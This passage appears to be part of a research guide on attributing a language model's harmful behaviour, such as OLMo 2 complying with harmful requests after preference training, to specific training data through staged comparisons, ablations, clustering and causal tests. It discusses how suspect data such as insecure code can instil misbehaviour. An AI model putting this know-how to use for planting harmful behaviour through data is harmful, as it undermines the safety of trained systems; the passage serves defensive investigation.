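1. **Find the stage.** Put the same prompts to saved copies of the model from before and after each stage of training. OLMo 2 almost never complied with the harmful requests before preference training, which narrowed the search to one dataset. If the behaviour appeared during reinforcement learning, the units to examine are the model's own rollouts.
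2. **Try a content filter.** Remove what it flags in that stage's data, retrain, and compare with random removal of the same size. If the behaviour disappears, attribution may be unnecessary.
3. **Remove whole groups.** Leave out each dataset or source in turn, with the same comparison. A large effect shows where to look next, even if most of the group is harmless.
4. **Cluster within the groups that matter.** Link changes in the model's answers to the training examples that push it the same way, then read the clusters. Mislabelled pairs or a shared format may be obvious at this point.
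5. **Score single examples.** Use the affected model itself and a target that contrasts good answers with bad ones. Check the top of the ranking for refusals before deleting anything, and correct wrong labels where possible.

Before naming suspicious data as the cause, an investigator has to show that it was in the training set, so a substitute corpus can't support a firm conclusion. Removing the data should then reduce the behaviour more than removing random data does, over several training runs and on prompts not used in the scoring. People should also check a sample of the judge's ratings. Xiao and Aranguri did this for 500 answers and found 90.6% agreement.

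If removing the suspect data has little effect, other data may be producing the same behaviour. Training a clean copy of the model on the suspect data alone can show whether that data can produce the behaviour. A harmless version of the data, such as secure code for the same tasks, should not produce it. If the suspect data passes this test but removing it changes nothing, it is one of several sufficient causes.
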